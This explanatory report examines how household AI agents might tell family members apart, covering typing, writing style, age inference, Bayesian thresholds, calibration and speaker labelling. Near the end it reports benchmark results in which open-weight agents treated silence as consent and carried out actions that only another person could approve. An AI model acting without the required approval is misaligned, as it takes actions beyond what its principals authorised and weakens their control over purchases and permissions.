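When Mia types her order on the family laptop, the system has no voice to match, but it can use how she presses the keys, what she asks for and how she words it. Software can collect these behavioral cues without asking anyone to say a phrase or look at a camera, and it can keep checking long after someone has signed in. But it needs hundreds of keystrokes, or many purchases or messages, before most of these cues point to a particular person.

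### Typing, touch and other movement

A keystroke check measures how long someone holds each key down and how long they pause between keys. The simplest of the four methods that Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* adds up the differences between a new sample and a person's usual timings:

distance = |x₁ − m₁| / s₁ + |x₂ − m₂| / s₂ + … + |xₖ − mₖ| / sₖ

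Here x is a timing in the new sample, m is the person's average for that timing, and s is how much it normally varies. Suppose Ana usually holds the first key of her password for 100 milliseconds, give or take 10, and then pauses for 150, give or take 50. Somebody now holds the key for 120 and pauses for 200. The distance is 20/10 + 50/50 = 3. The hold adds more to the distance than the pause, although it differs by fewer milliseconds, because Ana's holds are more regular. If the distance is small enough, the system accepts the typist as Ana.

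The study had 85 people type the same 40 short passwords, four times a week for eight weeks. This resembles a home where everyone knows the password and the system must work out who typed it. When the system compared samples from the same week, the equal error rate ranged from 14.6% for the best method to 27.2% for the worst. When the samples were seven weeks apart, the range was 25.5% to 37.1%. Error rose steadily with the time between samples for all four methods, including two neural networks. The researchers hadn't tuned those networks for this task, so a company might get lower error rates.

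Sessions in Ana's home stay open for months, so the stored keystroke timings are probably out of date by the time someone types the password again.

A system that monitors ordinary typing gets much more data. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) describes a test with 736 people in which the average of the false accept and false reject rates was 1.1%. For the worst fifth of participants, it was 2.9%. Each decision used 550 keystrokes, so the first came after about 200 seconds of typing. Later decisions came about every 20 seconds.

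The typing check suits long emails better than short requests to an agent. "Order the same headphones again" is 31 characters long, and Ana would have to type about 18 requests of that length before the system made its first decision. If Mia then took over the keyboard, the system would probably detect the change within about 12 such requests, since in the test it caught 92% of impostors within 385 keystrokes.

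Touch could help identify who is using a borrowed phone, since the owner may have unlocked it before handing it over. *FingerSlid* (2025) uses vibration to recognize a user's finger as it slides across a screen. On average, it correctly accepted legitimate users 95.9% of the time on a phone and 93.1% on a watch, where slides are shorter. It did slightly worse with the phone in the hand than on a table, because people grip a phone differently each time. These figures don't measure how often it would mistake another family member for the owner, which a household would also need to know.

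People's touch varies more in everyday use than in laboratory tests. In the default setup of *BioMoTouch* (2026), participants sat on a chair and pressed one marked area of one model of phone. Leo, by contrast, uses his tablet while lying on the sofa, in the car and with sticky fingers.

Mouse movements can be a cue in much the same way. A TV remote offers far less to measure, since choosing a show may take only ten button presses.

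### What people watch and buy

*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) examines whether a service can separate the people behind one account using only their movie ratings. Its method assumes that each person's tastes are fixed and, together with a film's features, predict how that person will rate it. It then tests whether one set of tastes can explain all the ratings on the account.

Suppose Leo gives every cartoon five stars and every courtroom drama one star, while Ben does the reverse. If they rate the same films, the best prediction from a single set of tastes is three stars for everything, which is off by two stars every time. Two sets of tastes can predict every rating exactly, once the method has grouped the ratings by person. But two sets nearly always fit at least a little better than one, even for a person living alone, so a statistical test has to check whether the improvement is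 too large to be due to chance.

Among about 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each, the method identified 4,072, or about 7.5%, as shared with high confidence. This count doesn't measure how often the method is wrong, and it probably misses many shared accounts because two people with similar tastes look like one person.

If Ana's family places two orders a week, the account will take nearly five years to collect as many orders as the 500 ratings. Grouping past choices is also more useful for recommendations than for attribution. A streaming service can improve its suggestions by working out that an account has two viewers, even if it never learns their names, but an agent has to decide who placed a particular order before the order goes through.

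The time of a request can help identify who is making it, and this takes less history. A cartoon requested at four on a weekday suggests Leo, though Dana might be putting it on for him.

### How people write to a chatbot

Researchers who identify authors by their style have traditionally worked with essays, novels and forum posts. Messages to a chatbot are much shorter and consist mostly of instructions. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether such messages still identify people, using 20 messages from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users. Half of the messages were shorter than 98 characters.

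The paper's most useful method counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few messages, and picks the known user whose past messages match best. Combined with a model that compares meanings, it identified the right user 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The table shows how often word counts alone picked the right user.

| Known users | 5 messages from each | 10 messages from each | 20 messages from each |
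|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| 500 | 43.5% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| 1,034 | 38.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first ten messages. Accuracy is also higher with fewer candidates, so it might be very high in a family of four.

The data in this study can't show whether the method would tell Ana from Mia, because its "users" are internet addresses. All the devices in a home usually share one public address, so some of these users may be whole households. If Ana and Mia had been in the study, they would probably have counted as one user. The researchers reasonably point out that shared addresses add noise and make their task harder.

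Word counts reflect topic as well as style. Someone who asks about the same video game every day is easy to recognize by the game's name. When Patel and colleagues used only features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of nouns, accuracy fell to 24.9%. They found that people's styles are distinctive on average but change with the task, since the same person writes differently when asking for code than when asking about history. In Ana's house, both parents may ask for help with Leo's fractions, so topic would separate them less well than it separates strangers.

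Guests were a bigger problem, with an equal error rate of 38.1% when the system also had to reject people it didn't know. This test was harsher than a home would be, because an outsider could resemble any of about 828 known users. But even with three enrolled members, the system would reject 38.1% of their messages unless it lowered the threshold. When the researchers allowed only 1% of outsiders to pass, the system recognized just 16.6% of genuine messages.

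Paraphrasing a message removes much of the evidence of who wrote it. Swapping adjectives and adverbs for synonyms made almost no difference, but accuracy fell from 64.2% to 42.9% when a program paraphrased whole messages. Mia could unintentionally cause a similar drop by asking a writing tool to tidy up her message.

A household agent could store a short description of how each person writes, such as "lowercase, no greeting, lots of abbreviations", instead of their messages. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) compares the two approaches. Language models named the right author 43.3% of the time at best when given samples of each candidate's writing, and 33.3% when given descriptions. The descriptions take up much less space, but they lose some of the detail that separates one writer from another.

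### Estimating who is a minor

Companies already use behavioral cues on a large scale to estimate age. The industry calls this age inference, to distinguish it from checking a document or estimating age from a face, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. This is easier than identifying a household member because the only answers are adult or minor. It is also the best test so far of how these cues work outside a laboratory.

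ChatGPT's age prediction began rolling out in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it is based on how long the account has existed, when the user is typically active, how they use the service over time and what age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. If the prediction is that the account may belong to someone under 18, or is uncertain, the system turns on extra protections. These now make up ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent and sexual content, among other things.

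OpenAI's announcement gave no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The same report put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so as many as 12 million minors could be misclassified. The real number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their true age at sign-up get the protections without any prediction.

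An outside test found no sign that the system worked. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as young teenagers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent roughly 1,000 messages about puberty, locker combinations, middle school homework and needing a ride from their parents. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when ChatGPT's replies stated that the user was 13.

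The system may need more than a week of history, since it looks at patterns over time, and the test covered only a few accounts. Still, a method that can't act on "I'm 13" within a week is too slow to protect a child who borrows a parent's account for an afternoon. (The institute behind the test gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, so it had no obvious financial reason to be harsh.)

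Age-prediction systems also misclassify adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults whom ChatGPT had placed in the teen version, many of whom minded having to give more personal details to get out of it. YouTube's similar system wrongly restricted many adults' accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). Even a low error rate can affect many people. Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia as belonging to under-16s, TechRepublic reports in *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, so a 1% error rate would mean more than 7,500 accounts were blocked by mistake.

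### When a child uses an adult's account

ChatGPT applies the teen version to an account, not a device. In *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, an OpenAI executive told The Indian Express that a teenager and an adult with separate accounts on one device can each get the right version. But if Mia uses Ana's login, they share one age category, which depends on their combined behavior.

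If Ana does most of the chatting, the account will probably look adult, and Mia will get the adult version. If Mia uses it enough that the account looks like a teenager's, Ana will get the teen version. Ana can then prove her age with a selfie or an identity document, and ChatGPT removes the protections. After that, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account, so Mia gets the adult version too, and nothing she types later will restart the check.

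Mia could have her own account, but Leo is too young for one, because ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13.

A system could estimate the age of whoever is using it now. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for clues within a single conversation, such as school timetables, exams, rent or work shifts. On 1,665 test conversations in Chinese, none of which stated the speaker's age, the model identified 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the people it flagged were minors. Fifty adults who judged 40 of the conversations, including many of the harder ones, were right 72.6% of the time.

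Half of the test conversations simulated minors, which makes the second figure look better than it would if minors were a smaller share of users. The system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. At the same error rates, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults in a group of 1,000 users that included 100 minors, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. A language model wrote the conversations, and real teenagers may leave fewer clues.

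Speech also gives clues about age, but general-purpose AI models don't use them reliably. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played three models recordings of 250 children aged about 8 to 11 and asked whether each speaker was over 13. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered yes, excluding refusals.

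| Model | 30-second clips | 6-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 5.0% | 29.7% |

Given only a written transcript of the longer clips, Gemini and GPT-4o both classified more than half of the children as over 13. Many voice products still convert speech to text before passing it to the language model, which removes the sound of a child's voice. Such a product would often mistake an eight-year-old like Leo for a teenager.

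Children who fail an age check can also try again. In another test with background noise, Gemini was wrong in only 6.1% of its answers, but each child got 27 tries, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. Asking the model for an age as well, and treating the speaker as over 13 only if both answers agreed, brought the error rate below 3% in most of the tests. All the speakers were children, so the study doesn't show how many adults this rule would mistake for children.

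A faulty software library, rather than the children's voices, caused some of the failures. It scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which estimated one seven-year-old's age as 48 and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The researchers spent months looking for other explanations before they found the fault. A company that tests its age check once and then updates the software around it could easily miss a similar fault.

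### When Ben shops for Mia

A user's choices and wording reveal habits that several people may share. When Ben looks for a winter coat in Mia's size, his searches look like hers. When Ana asks a chatbot to explain a ninth-grade chemistry problem, her question looks like a ninth grader's.

More history won't necessarily help a system tell household members apart. Suppose that, over a year, the account receives 20 requests for teenage clothes: 12 from Mia, six from Ana and two from Ben. A system that has correctly learned that such requests usually come from Mia will attribute all 20 to her and be wrong eight times. Because all three people make the same kind of request, these errors would continue even with ten years of data.

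A language model can sometimes do better by looking for clues in the request about who is making it. Zhang and colleagues told their system to check whether each clue describes the speaker now, the speaker's past, or a parent or child the speaker mentions. In "My daughter needs a coat for school," for example, the school clue describes the daughter. This works only when people explain themselves, and most people shopping for a coat just type "navy parka, size small."

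For some tasks, an agent can rely on habits even if it misidentifies the person asking. If Ben asks for "the same headphones" because Mia has lost hers, an agent that mistakes him for Mia will still order the right pair, because the choice of product depends more on who will use it than on who asked. But permission depends more on who is asking. If Ana lets Ben spend $280 and Mia nothing, the same agent might refuse an order that Ben was entitled to place.

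The opposite mistake, taking Mia for Ana, could cost more. Mia knows which brands Ana buys and roughly how Ana writes. If Mia wants a $280 pair of headphones, she can ask for the kind of thing Ana always orders, at a time when Ana usually shops. A visitor couldn't imitate Ana nearly as well. Choices and writing style are therefore least reliable for distinguishing the account holder from the people who know them best.

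Movement patterns such as typing rhythm depend less on whom a person is shopping for, since Ben types the same way whether he is buying a coat for himself or for Mia. They can still fail to identify him if the stored typing sample is old or the keyboard is new. But if the typing rhythm on the laptop looks like Ben's while the shopping looks like Mia's, Ben is most likely buying something for Mia.

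### What constant profiling costs

Unlike a fingerprint check, which requires someone to touch a sensor, behavioral checks run in the background, and the people they analyze may never find out. Patel and colleagues warn that users may not realize that routine messages to a chatbot can identify them. If Mia opened a second account to ask about something private, a company could in principle link it to the first by her writing style.

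If Dana borrows the laptop to check a bus timetable, a system that monitors typing has to analyze hers to conclude that she isn't Ana, even though Dana never agreed to this. The system could delete the measurements at once, which would be a sensible rule for anyone it doesn't recognize, but it would then have to analyze her typing again on every visit.

Limiting data collection protects a family's privacy but makes identification less accurate. Ten messages identify people better than five, and several hundred ratings separate viewers better than 50. Typing samples become outdated within weeks, so a system has to keep collecting new ones to stay accurate.

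Some people can avoid a behavioral check only by giving up other data. Ana can opt out of ChatGPT's age prediction, if that option is available to her, by verifying her age with a selfie or an identity document. The company that verifies her age deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only her date of birth or an age estimate. Mia can't opt out this way because she is a minor.

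A common reply is that the analysis can stay on the device, which is realistic for typing. The simple method described earlier needs only 54 timings for a ten-character password, and any laptop can store and compare those. Apple's HomeView display already handles faces and voices in a similar way.

Keeping the analysis at home offers less privacy for choices and language, because the company has to receive an order to fill it and a message to answer it. It would prevent the company from building a separate profile of each person, but it would not hide what they bought or wrote. ChatGPT's age prediction depends on account records that OpenAI already holds.

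Keeping the data on the device also doesn't protect people from one another. Song and colleagues found that on many shared streaming accounts, every user can see what the others watched, when and from where. They suggest showing everyone more of this activity, so that users know how the others use the account. If the system also put a name on each entry, the history would show how each person spends their evenings, and Ben could still read it on the living-room television.

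Profiling is easiest to justify when it protects a child, but even then it can be used more narrowly than it is today. Zhang and colleagues use a separate step to decide whether a request calls for an age estimate, so that a mention of school doesn't trigger one. They also advise against basing high-stakes automatic decisions on the estimate alone, and recommend providing a way to appeal. In Ana's home, the agent could estimate age when somebody asks for something unsuitable for children, but not when somebody asks for the bus timetable.

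## Combining the cues and setting a threshold

When somebody in Ana's kitchen orders headphones, the agent may have a voice match, a phone within range, the time of day and an order history to go on. No single cue is enough to identify the person. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can combine the cues into one probability that a particular person is asking. The agent can then weigh how likely a mistake is against how serious it would be.

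### From a voice match to a probability

The calculation starts with the prior, which is the probability that Ana is asking, estimated before the agent takes the voice into account. If Ana makes 60% of the requests on the speaker and Mia makes the other 40%, the prior is 60%. In odds, that is 60 to 40, or 1.5.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors Ana over Mia. It is the chance of getting that evidence if Ana is speaking, divided by the chance of getting it if Mia is. Bayes' rule multiplies the two numbers:

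odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the system accepts a voice as Ana's, and only Ana or Mia could be speaking. This example uses the 9.83% equal error rate that Mishra and Kinnunen measured between relatives in celebrity clips, which isn't the operating point of any product. At that rate, the system accepts 90.17% of Ana's requests and 9.83% of Mia's, so the likelihood ratio is 90.17 / 9.83, or about 9.2. The odds that Ana is speaking rise from 1.5 to 13.8, which is a probability of 13.8 / 14.8, or 93.2%.

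If Ana makes only 10% of the requests, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1.02 to 1, a probability of 50.5%. With the same software and the same match, crediting the request to Ana is now little better than tossing a coin. People who rarely use the speaker will therefore need to confirm who they are more often than frequent users.

A company can't easily learn the right prior, because nobody records who makes each of a family's everyday requests. It could count how often the system has accepted a voice as Ana's, but that count includes the system's mistakes. If Ana really makes 10% of the requests, the system will correctly accept 9.0% of all requests as hers and wrongly accept another 8.8% that are Mia's. Using the resulting 17.9% as the prior would raise the calculated probability from 50.5% to 67%, with no new evidence about who is speaking.

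The prior should also fit the request. Ana may make 60% of all requests but hardly any of the orders for video games.

### When to ask

An agent that isn't sure who is speaking can act anyway or ask first. It should ask when:

probability of error × loss from an error > cost of asking

Suppose a question costs $0.20, about 20 seconds of somebody's time at $36 an hour. With a 6.8% chance that the speaker is Mia, a $50 order carries an expected loss of $3.39, so the agent should ask. If playing the wrong playlist would cause $0.50 worth of annoyance, the expected loss is $0.03, so the agent should play the music without asking. At this level of risk, the voice match alone justifies acting only if a mistake would cost less than about $2.95.

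For the $50 order, the risk has to fall to $0.20 / $50, or 0.4%, which means odds of 249 to 1 in Ana's favor. The odds start at 1.5, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 249 / 1.5, or 166, but the voice match has a ratio of about 9.

The table gives the likelihood ratio that other requests would need, assuming that the family loses the full amount if the agent is wrong.

| Request | Loss if wrong | Highest acceptable risk | Ratio needed if Ana makes 60% of requests | Ratio needed if Ana makes 10% |
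|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist | $0.50 | 40% | 1 | 13.5 |
| Snacks | $5 | 4% | 16 | 216 |
| Order from the example | $50 | 0.4% | 166 | 2,241 |
| Ana's headphones | $280 | 0.07% | 933 | 12,591 |

Voice researchers use the same reasoning. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the best threshold depends only on the prior and how serious each of the two kinds of error is, and this rule is optimal only if the system knows the true probabilities. The playlist needs almost no evidence and the headphones need a great deal, so a single threshold can't be right for both.

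Experiments with AI agents support taking the stakes into account. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate how much an answer would improve their decision, and ask only if the expected gain exceeded the penalty for asking. In one test, the models guessed animals for 1 point each and diagnosed illnesses for 10. When the penalty was small, this method scored 14.14, while the best fixed confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The models asked what people wanted or what was wrong with them, rather than who they were, but faced the same choice between acting and asking.

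The loss also depends on how easily the family can correct a mistake. If Ana gets a notification and can cancel the $50 order within an hour, a mistake might cost her $2 worth of trouble. The expected loss is then $0.14, and the agent should place the order without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares asking first with acting and accepting a correction afterwards. That agent satisfied about 6% more of its users' preferences than an agent that always asked.

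Too many questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. A participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often agents should ask for confirmation, said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The cost of a question may also rise when several agents compete for one person's attention, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines. If Ana has already answered six questions during dinner, the seventh probably costs her more than $0.20.

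Whoever assigns weights to these outcomes largely decides when the agent asks. A retailer may worry that a question will lose it a sale, while Ana worries about paying for Mia's headphones. If the company counts only its own losses, its agent will ask too rarely. Privacy is even harder to weigh, since there is no obvious way to put a number on the harm of Mia learning about Ana's biopsy.

### Adding more cues

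If the voice match isn't enough, the agent can multiply in the likelihood ratios of other cues. The voice row below uses the rates from the example, and the other rows are invented.

| Cue | Share of Ana's requests | Share of Mia's requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system accepts the voice as Ana's | 90.17% | 9.83% | 9.2 |
| Ana's phone is within range | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| It is a weekday morning | 40% | 20% | 2 |
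| Ana has bought the product before | 60% | 20% | 3 |

The four cues all point to Ana, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 83. With a 60% prior that she is the user, the risk that it is someone else falls to 0.8% and the expected loss on the $50 order falls to $0.40, but the agent should still ask.

The combined ratio of 83 is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent for each speaker, meaning that once the agent knows who is speaking, one cue doesn't help it predict another. On weekday mornings the whole family may be at breakfast, with Ana's phone in range for nearly all of her requests and nearly all of Mia's. The phone then adds no evidence beyond the time of day, so the combined ratio is 55 and the expected loss is $0.60.

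Two cues from the same recording are likely to overlap even more. Suppose a company runs a second voice model with the same error rates as the first. If the models' errors were independent, two acceptances would have a combined ratio of about 84. But both models use the same two seconds of speech, recorded in the same noisy kitchen. If, among requests that passed the first model, the second accepts 95% of Ana's and half of Mia's, its acceptance multiplies the ratio by only 1.9, to about 17.

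Voice and face seem to complement each other better, perhaps because dishwasher noise disrupts voice recognition and a crowded picture disrupts face recognition. In the simulated households of Chen and colleagues, adding the face to voice removed most of the errors. They also tried session data, which shows whether two requests came from the same stretch of use. It reduced the error rate for voice alone from 2.41% to 1.83%, but made no difference once the system also had the face. Each of their "sessions" was a YouTube video with one target speaker, whereas in a real kitchen Mia might make a request during Ana's session.

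A company can deal with overlap between cues by fitting one model to all of them together. Logistic regression, a common choice, learns a weight for each cue and gives less weight to one that mostly repeats another. It needs many requests whose speaker is known, ideally from families rather than strangers. Even then, Mia can deliberately order something that Ana often buys, so a weight learned from honest requests would overstate how strongly that cue points to Ana.

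### Guests and "unknown"

So far we have assumed that the speaker is either Ana or Mia. A system built on this assumption has to divide all the probability between them, even when the voice fits neither.

Suppose Dana speaks, and the system gets low scores against both members. Such scores are rare for Ana and even rarer for Mia, but common for guests. With invented figures, the calculation is:

| Speaker | Prior | Chance of scores this low | Prior × chance | Probability |
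|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.5% | 0.30% | 13% |
| Mia | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Guest | 10% | 20% | 2.00% | 86% |

Without the guest row, the system would calculate a 91% probability that Ana is speaking. It would treat weak evidence for Ana over Mia as strong evidence for Ana.

Sholokhov and colleagues allow for guests with an extra group that has its own prior. In one of their methods, that prior comes from a tuned threshold, not from how often guests speak. A real home would need a prior that changes, because a guest is much more likely to speak during one of Dana's visits or at Leo's birthday party than at midnight. *openFEAT* (2022) instead includes guests' requests when training the model that adjusts a household's voiceprints.

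The system also needs to be able to answer "unknown" when the evidence is inconclusive. "Guest" is a different answer, because it means the system has concluded that the speaker isn't an enrolled member. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a home agent whose voice matching always returns either a member's name or "guest". If Ana and Mia both score well, the agent gets whichever name scored slightly higher.

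With "unknown" available, the system can report that the speaker is either Ana or Mia without choosing between them. The agent could still turn on the lights for either of them. The system names fewer speakers this way, but it is right more often when it does name one. *AMECxSV* (2026), a paper on matching voices across languages, cites earlier work on withholding a decision when a recording doesn't resemble the data used to set up the system. A first request from a new, echoing bathroom would be a good time to withhold one.

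### When the probabilities are wrong

A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the requests it attributes to Ana with 93% probability, about 93% should be hers. The cost rule depends on calibration because if the true figure is 85%, the expected loss on the $50 order is $7.50, not $3.39.

To turn a raw voice score into a probability, a company has to learn the conversion from recordings whose speakers it knows. Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 isn't enough. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) likewise notes that a score rescaled to the range of a likelihood ratio may not behave like one.

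The choice of those recordings strongly affects the estimated risk. A company that used the kinship study's combined equal error rate of 5.41%, which mostly reflects comparisons between strangers, would calculate a likelihood ratio of 17.5 and put the risk that Mia is speaking at 3.7%. The model accepts relatives more often than this rate implies, so the real risk is at least 6.5%.

Adjusting scores with recordings from the home itself can make identification worse. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, adjusted each person's scores by comparing their enrollment recordings with everyone else's. On recordings of real meetings with 53 enrolled speakers, the standard methods reduced the share of speech segments accepted under the right name from 82% to between 42% and 48%, while the share of outsiders accepted stayed at 1%. Voices recorded in the same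 meeting scored as more alike because they shared a room and a microphone. The adjustment treated this as a resemblance between the people and lowered their scores, while false accepts became concentrated on those who had enrolled elsewhere.

Something similar could happen in Ana's home if she enrolls on her phone and the others enroll on the kitchen speaker. The adjustment would lower Ben's and Mia's scores, and more of other people's requests would pass as Ana's. Heo and colleagues raised the 82% to 85% by checking whether a new recording resembled the other enrolled voices in the same pattern as the person's own enrollment did, but they didn't test this method on families.

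A common measure of calibration is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) uses for writing style. Applied to Ana's voice, it is:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over Ana's requests + average of log₂(1 + LR) over other people's requests]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the system reports for each request. A lower cost is better, and a system that always reports 1, which gives the agent no information, has a cost of 1. Mistakes add more to the cost when they are more confident. If Mia is speaking, a reported ratio of 9.2 adds 3.3 to the sum in the second average, and a ratio of 1,000 adds 10. The same paper advises that the test data should match the conditions of use as closely as possible.

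### Asking "Is this Ana?" or demanding proof

The cost rule assumed that the person would answer correctly, but Mia can answer "yes" to "Is this Ana?" *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember preferences, adds the chance of a wrong answer to the cost of asking.

Proof, such as a fingerprint on Ana's phone, takes more effort and is harder to fake. The US standards agency NIST requires that a biometric check used for authentication wrongly match no more than 1 in 10,000 people, and recommends that it fail to match the right person less than 5% of the time. A match from a check that meets both standards has a likelihood ratio of at least 9,500. NIST doesn't allow voice matching for this purpose.

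The next table compares the options for the $50 order after the voice match, when the chance that Mia is speaking is 6.8%. It uses an assumed cost of $0.50 for the effort of providing proof and leaves out the occasions when Ana has to try twice.

| What the agent does | Effort | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the order | $0 | $3.39 | $3.39 |
| Asks, and Mia always answers honestly | $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 |
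| Asks, and Mia falsely says "yes" 30% of the time | $0.20 | $1.02 | $1.22 |
| Demands proof that wrongly accepts Mia 1 time in 10,000 | $0.50 | Less than $0.01 | $0.50 |

On these figures, asking is cheaper as long as Mia would falsely say "yes" less than about 9% of the time. Most mix-ups are probably honest, and asking works well for those. It adds little when someone has a reason to lie, and that reason may be stronger for more expensive orders.

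The ratio of 9,500 may also be too high within a family. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, certifies fingerprint and face systems. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for test groups with nobody under 18 and advises against including identical twins, so a certificate doesn't show how well a system tells Ana from her teenage daughter. If the phone also accepts a passcode that Mia knows, the biometric error rate hardly matters. If she used the passcode in one of every five attempts to pass as Ana, the likelihood ratio would be about 5, lower than the voice match's.

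### How much testing a claim needs

For a company's voice matching to be good enough to place the $50 order without asking a question, it needs a likelihood ratio of 166. At the same true accept rate of 90.17%, that requires a false accept rate of 90.17% / 166, or about 0.54%. The false accept rate in the kinship study was 18 times as high.

To support the claim, the company could test the system on relatives and hope to find no false accepts. If the true rate were 0.54%, the chance of n independent trials without an error would be:

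(1 − 0.0054)ⁿ

This falls to 5% after about 550 trials. So if a system makes no errors in 550 trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.54%. A shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit after n error-free trials at roughly 3/n, gives almost the same answer.

One false accept would raise the requirement to about 870 trials, and two to about 1,160. A system also needs a true false-accept rate well below 0.54% to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would complete 550 trials without a false accept only 58% of the time.

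Tests on strangers can get many comparisons from few people, because the tester can compare everyone with everyone else. The FIDO Alliance gets 29,890 pairs from 245 people this way. Since the same person appears in many pairs, it estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, not individual comparisons. Tests on relatives get far fewer pairs, because each person can be compared only with their own relatives. For example, 244 people made up of mothers and their daughters would give only 122 pairs.

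Mishra and Kinnunen had only 247 pairs of relatives. Even if a system made no errors in one trial per pair and the pairs were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be 1.2%, which would support a likelihood ratio of only about 75. Repeated requests would help. Under the earlier assumption about how similar a pair's results are, 119 mother-and-daughter pairs making 50 requests each would be worth about 550 independent trials.

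All this applies to a $50 order in a home where Ana makes 60% of the requests. Ordering Ana's $280 headphones would require about 3,100 independent trials without an error. If Ana made only 10% of the requests, even the $50 order would require about 7,400 such trials.

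## Passing the speaker's identity to the agent

Recognizing Ana's voice is of little use unless the program that places the order receives her name with the request. Her name must stay attached to the request while other people talk and when the agent calls a tool. A tool is a function, such as "place an order" or "read the calendar", that the agent can run on another service.

Suppose Ana says, "Order the same headphones again," and the agent asks whether she means the $280 pair. Before she can answer, Leo calls out, "Make it two." He may want to add a second pair to Ana's order or place his own order, or he may be talking to Ben about something else. The agent has to decide whether the order has changed and whose order it is now.

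### How the name reaches the agent

Homebot, the open-source home agent that Ye and colleagues describe, labels a spoken request with the best-matching member's name, or with "guest" if no match is good enough. It includes the label in the metadata accompanying the transcribed words, where the language model can take it into account.

Homebot starts a new conversation whenever somebody says the wake word, and it doesn't carry over earlier spoken conversations. If Ana walks away and Leo wakes the speaker ten minutes later, he can't accidentally continue her order. There is less protection within a conversation. When the agent asks a question, Homebot starts listening again without a wake word, so if Leo said "make it two," the agent would receive that as the answer to a question meant for Ana.

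Ye and colleagues don't say whether Homebot matches the voice again at each turn. If it doesn't, it will label Leo's remark with Ana's name. Matching every turn would fix this but would create more chances for error. A system that labels each turn correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will label all four turns of a short conversation correctly only 81% of the time.

The label also doesn't limit what the agent can do. Homebot offers the language model every registered tool on every request. Before running a tool, it checks that the tool exists and that the details are in the right format. The published design doesn't include a check on whether the identified member may use the tool. Ye and colleagues report no tests of how well the system works.

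Language models add another difficulty because developers train them on conversations with one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single "user" role. To serve a family, a developer has to put everyone's words into that role, with each speaker's name in front. The model receives the name as ordinary text and may overlook or misapply it.

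### Whose request "make it two" changes

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests situations much like Leo's interruption. It has 1,152 short audio scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin, in which two or three people talk before one of them asks the agent for something. An agent passes a scene only if its answer and any tool calls meet every requirement. The highest pass rates were 66.8% in English, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 54.5% in Mandarin, from GPT Realtime 2.1.

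In one type of scene, people make separate requests and then correct them. A later remark may sound like a change to somebody else's request when the speaker is correcting their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.1% of these scenes in English and GPT Realtime 2.1 passed 51.0%. In another type, somebody asks for an action that only another person may approve. GPT Realtime 2.1 passed 86.5% of those and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76.0%. Leo's remark calls for both skills, since the agent has to work out what he wants changed and whether he may change it.

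Ana might say nothing because she is pouring coffee. In scenes where the person in charge had not given a view, the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, treated silence as consent and went ahead 28.6% of the time. Giving them a written transcript that correctly named every speaker didn't help, and they still went ahead 33.3% of the time.

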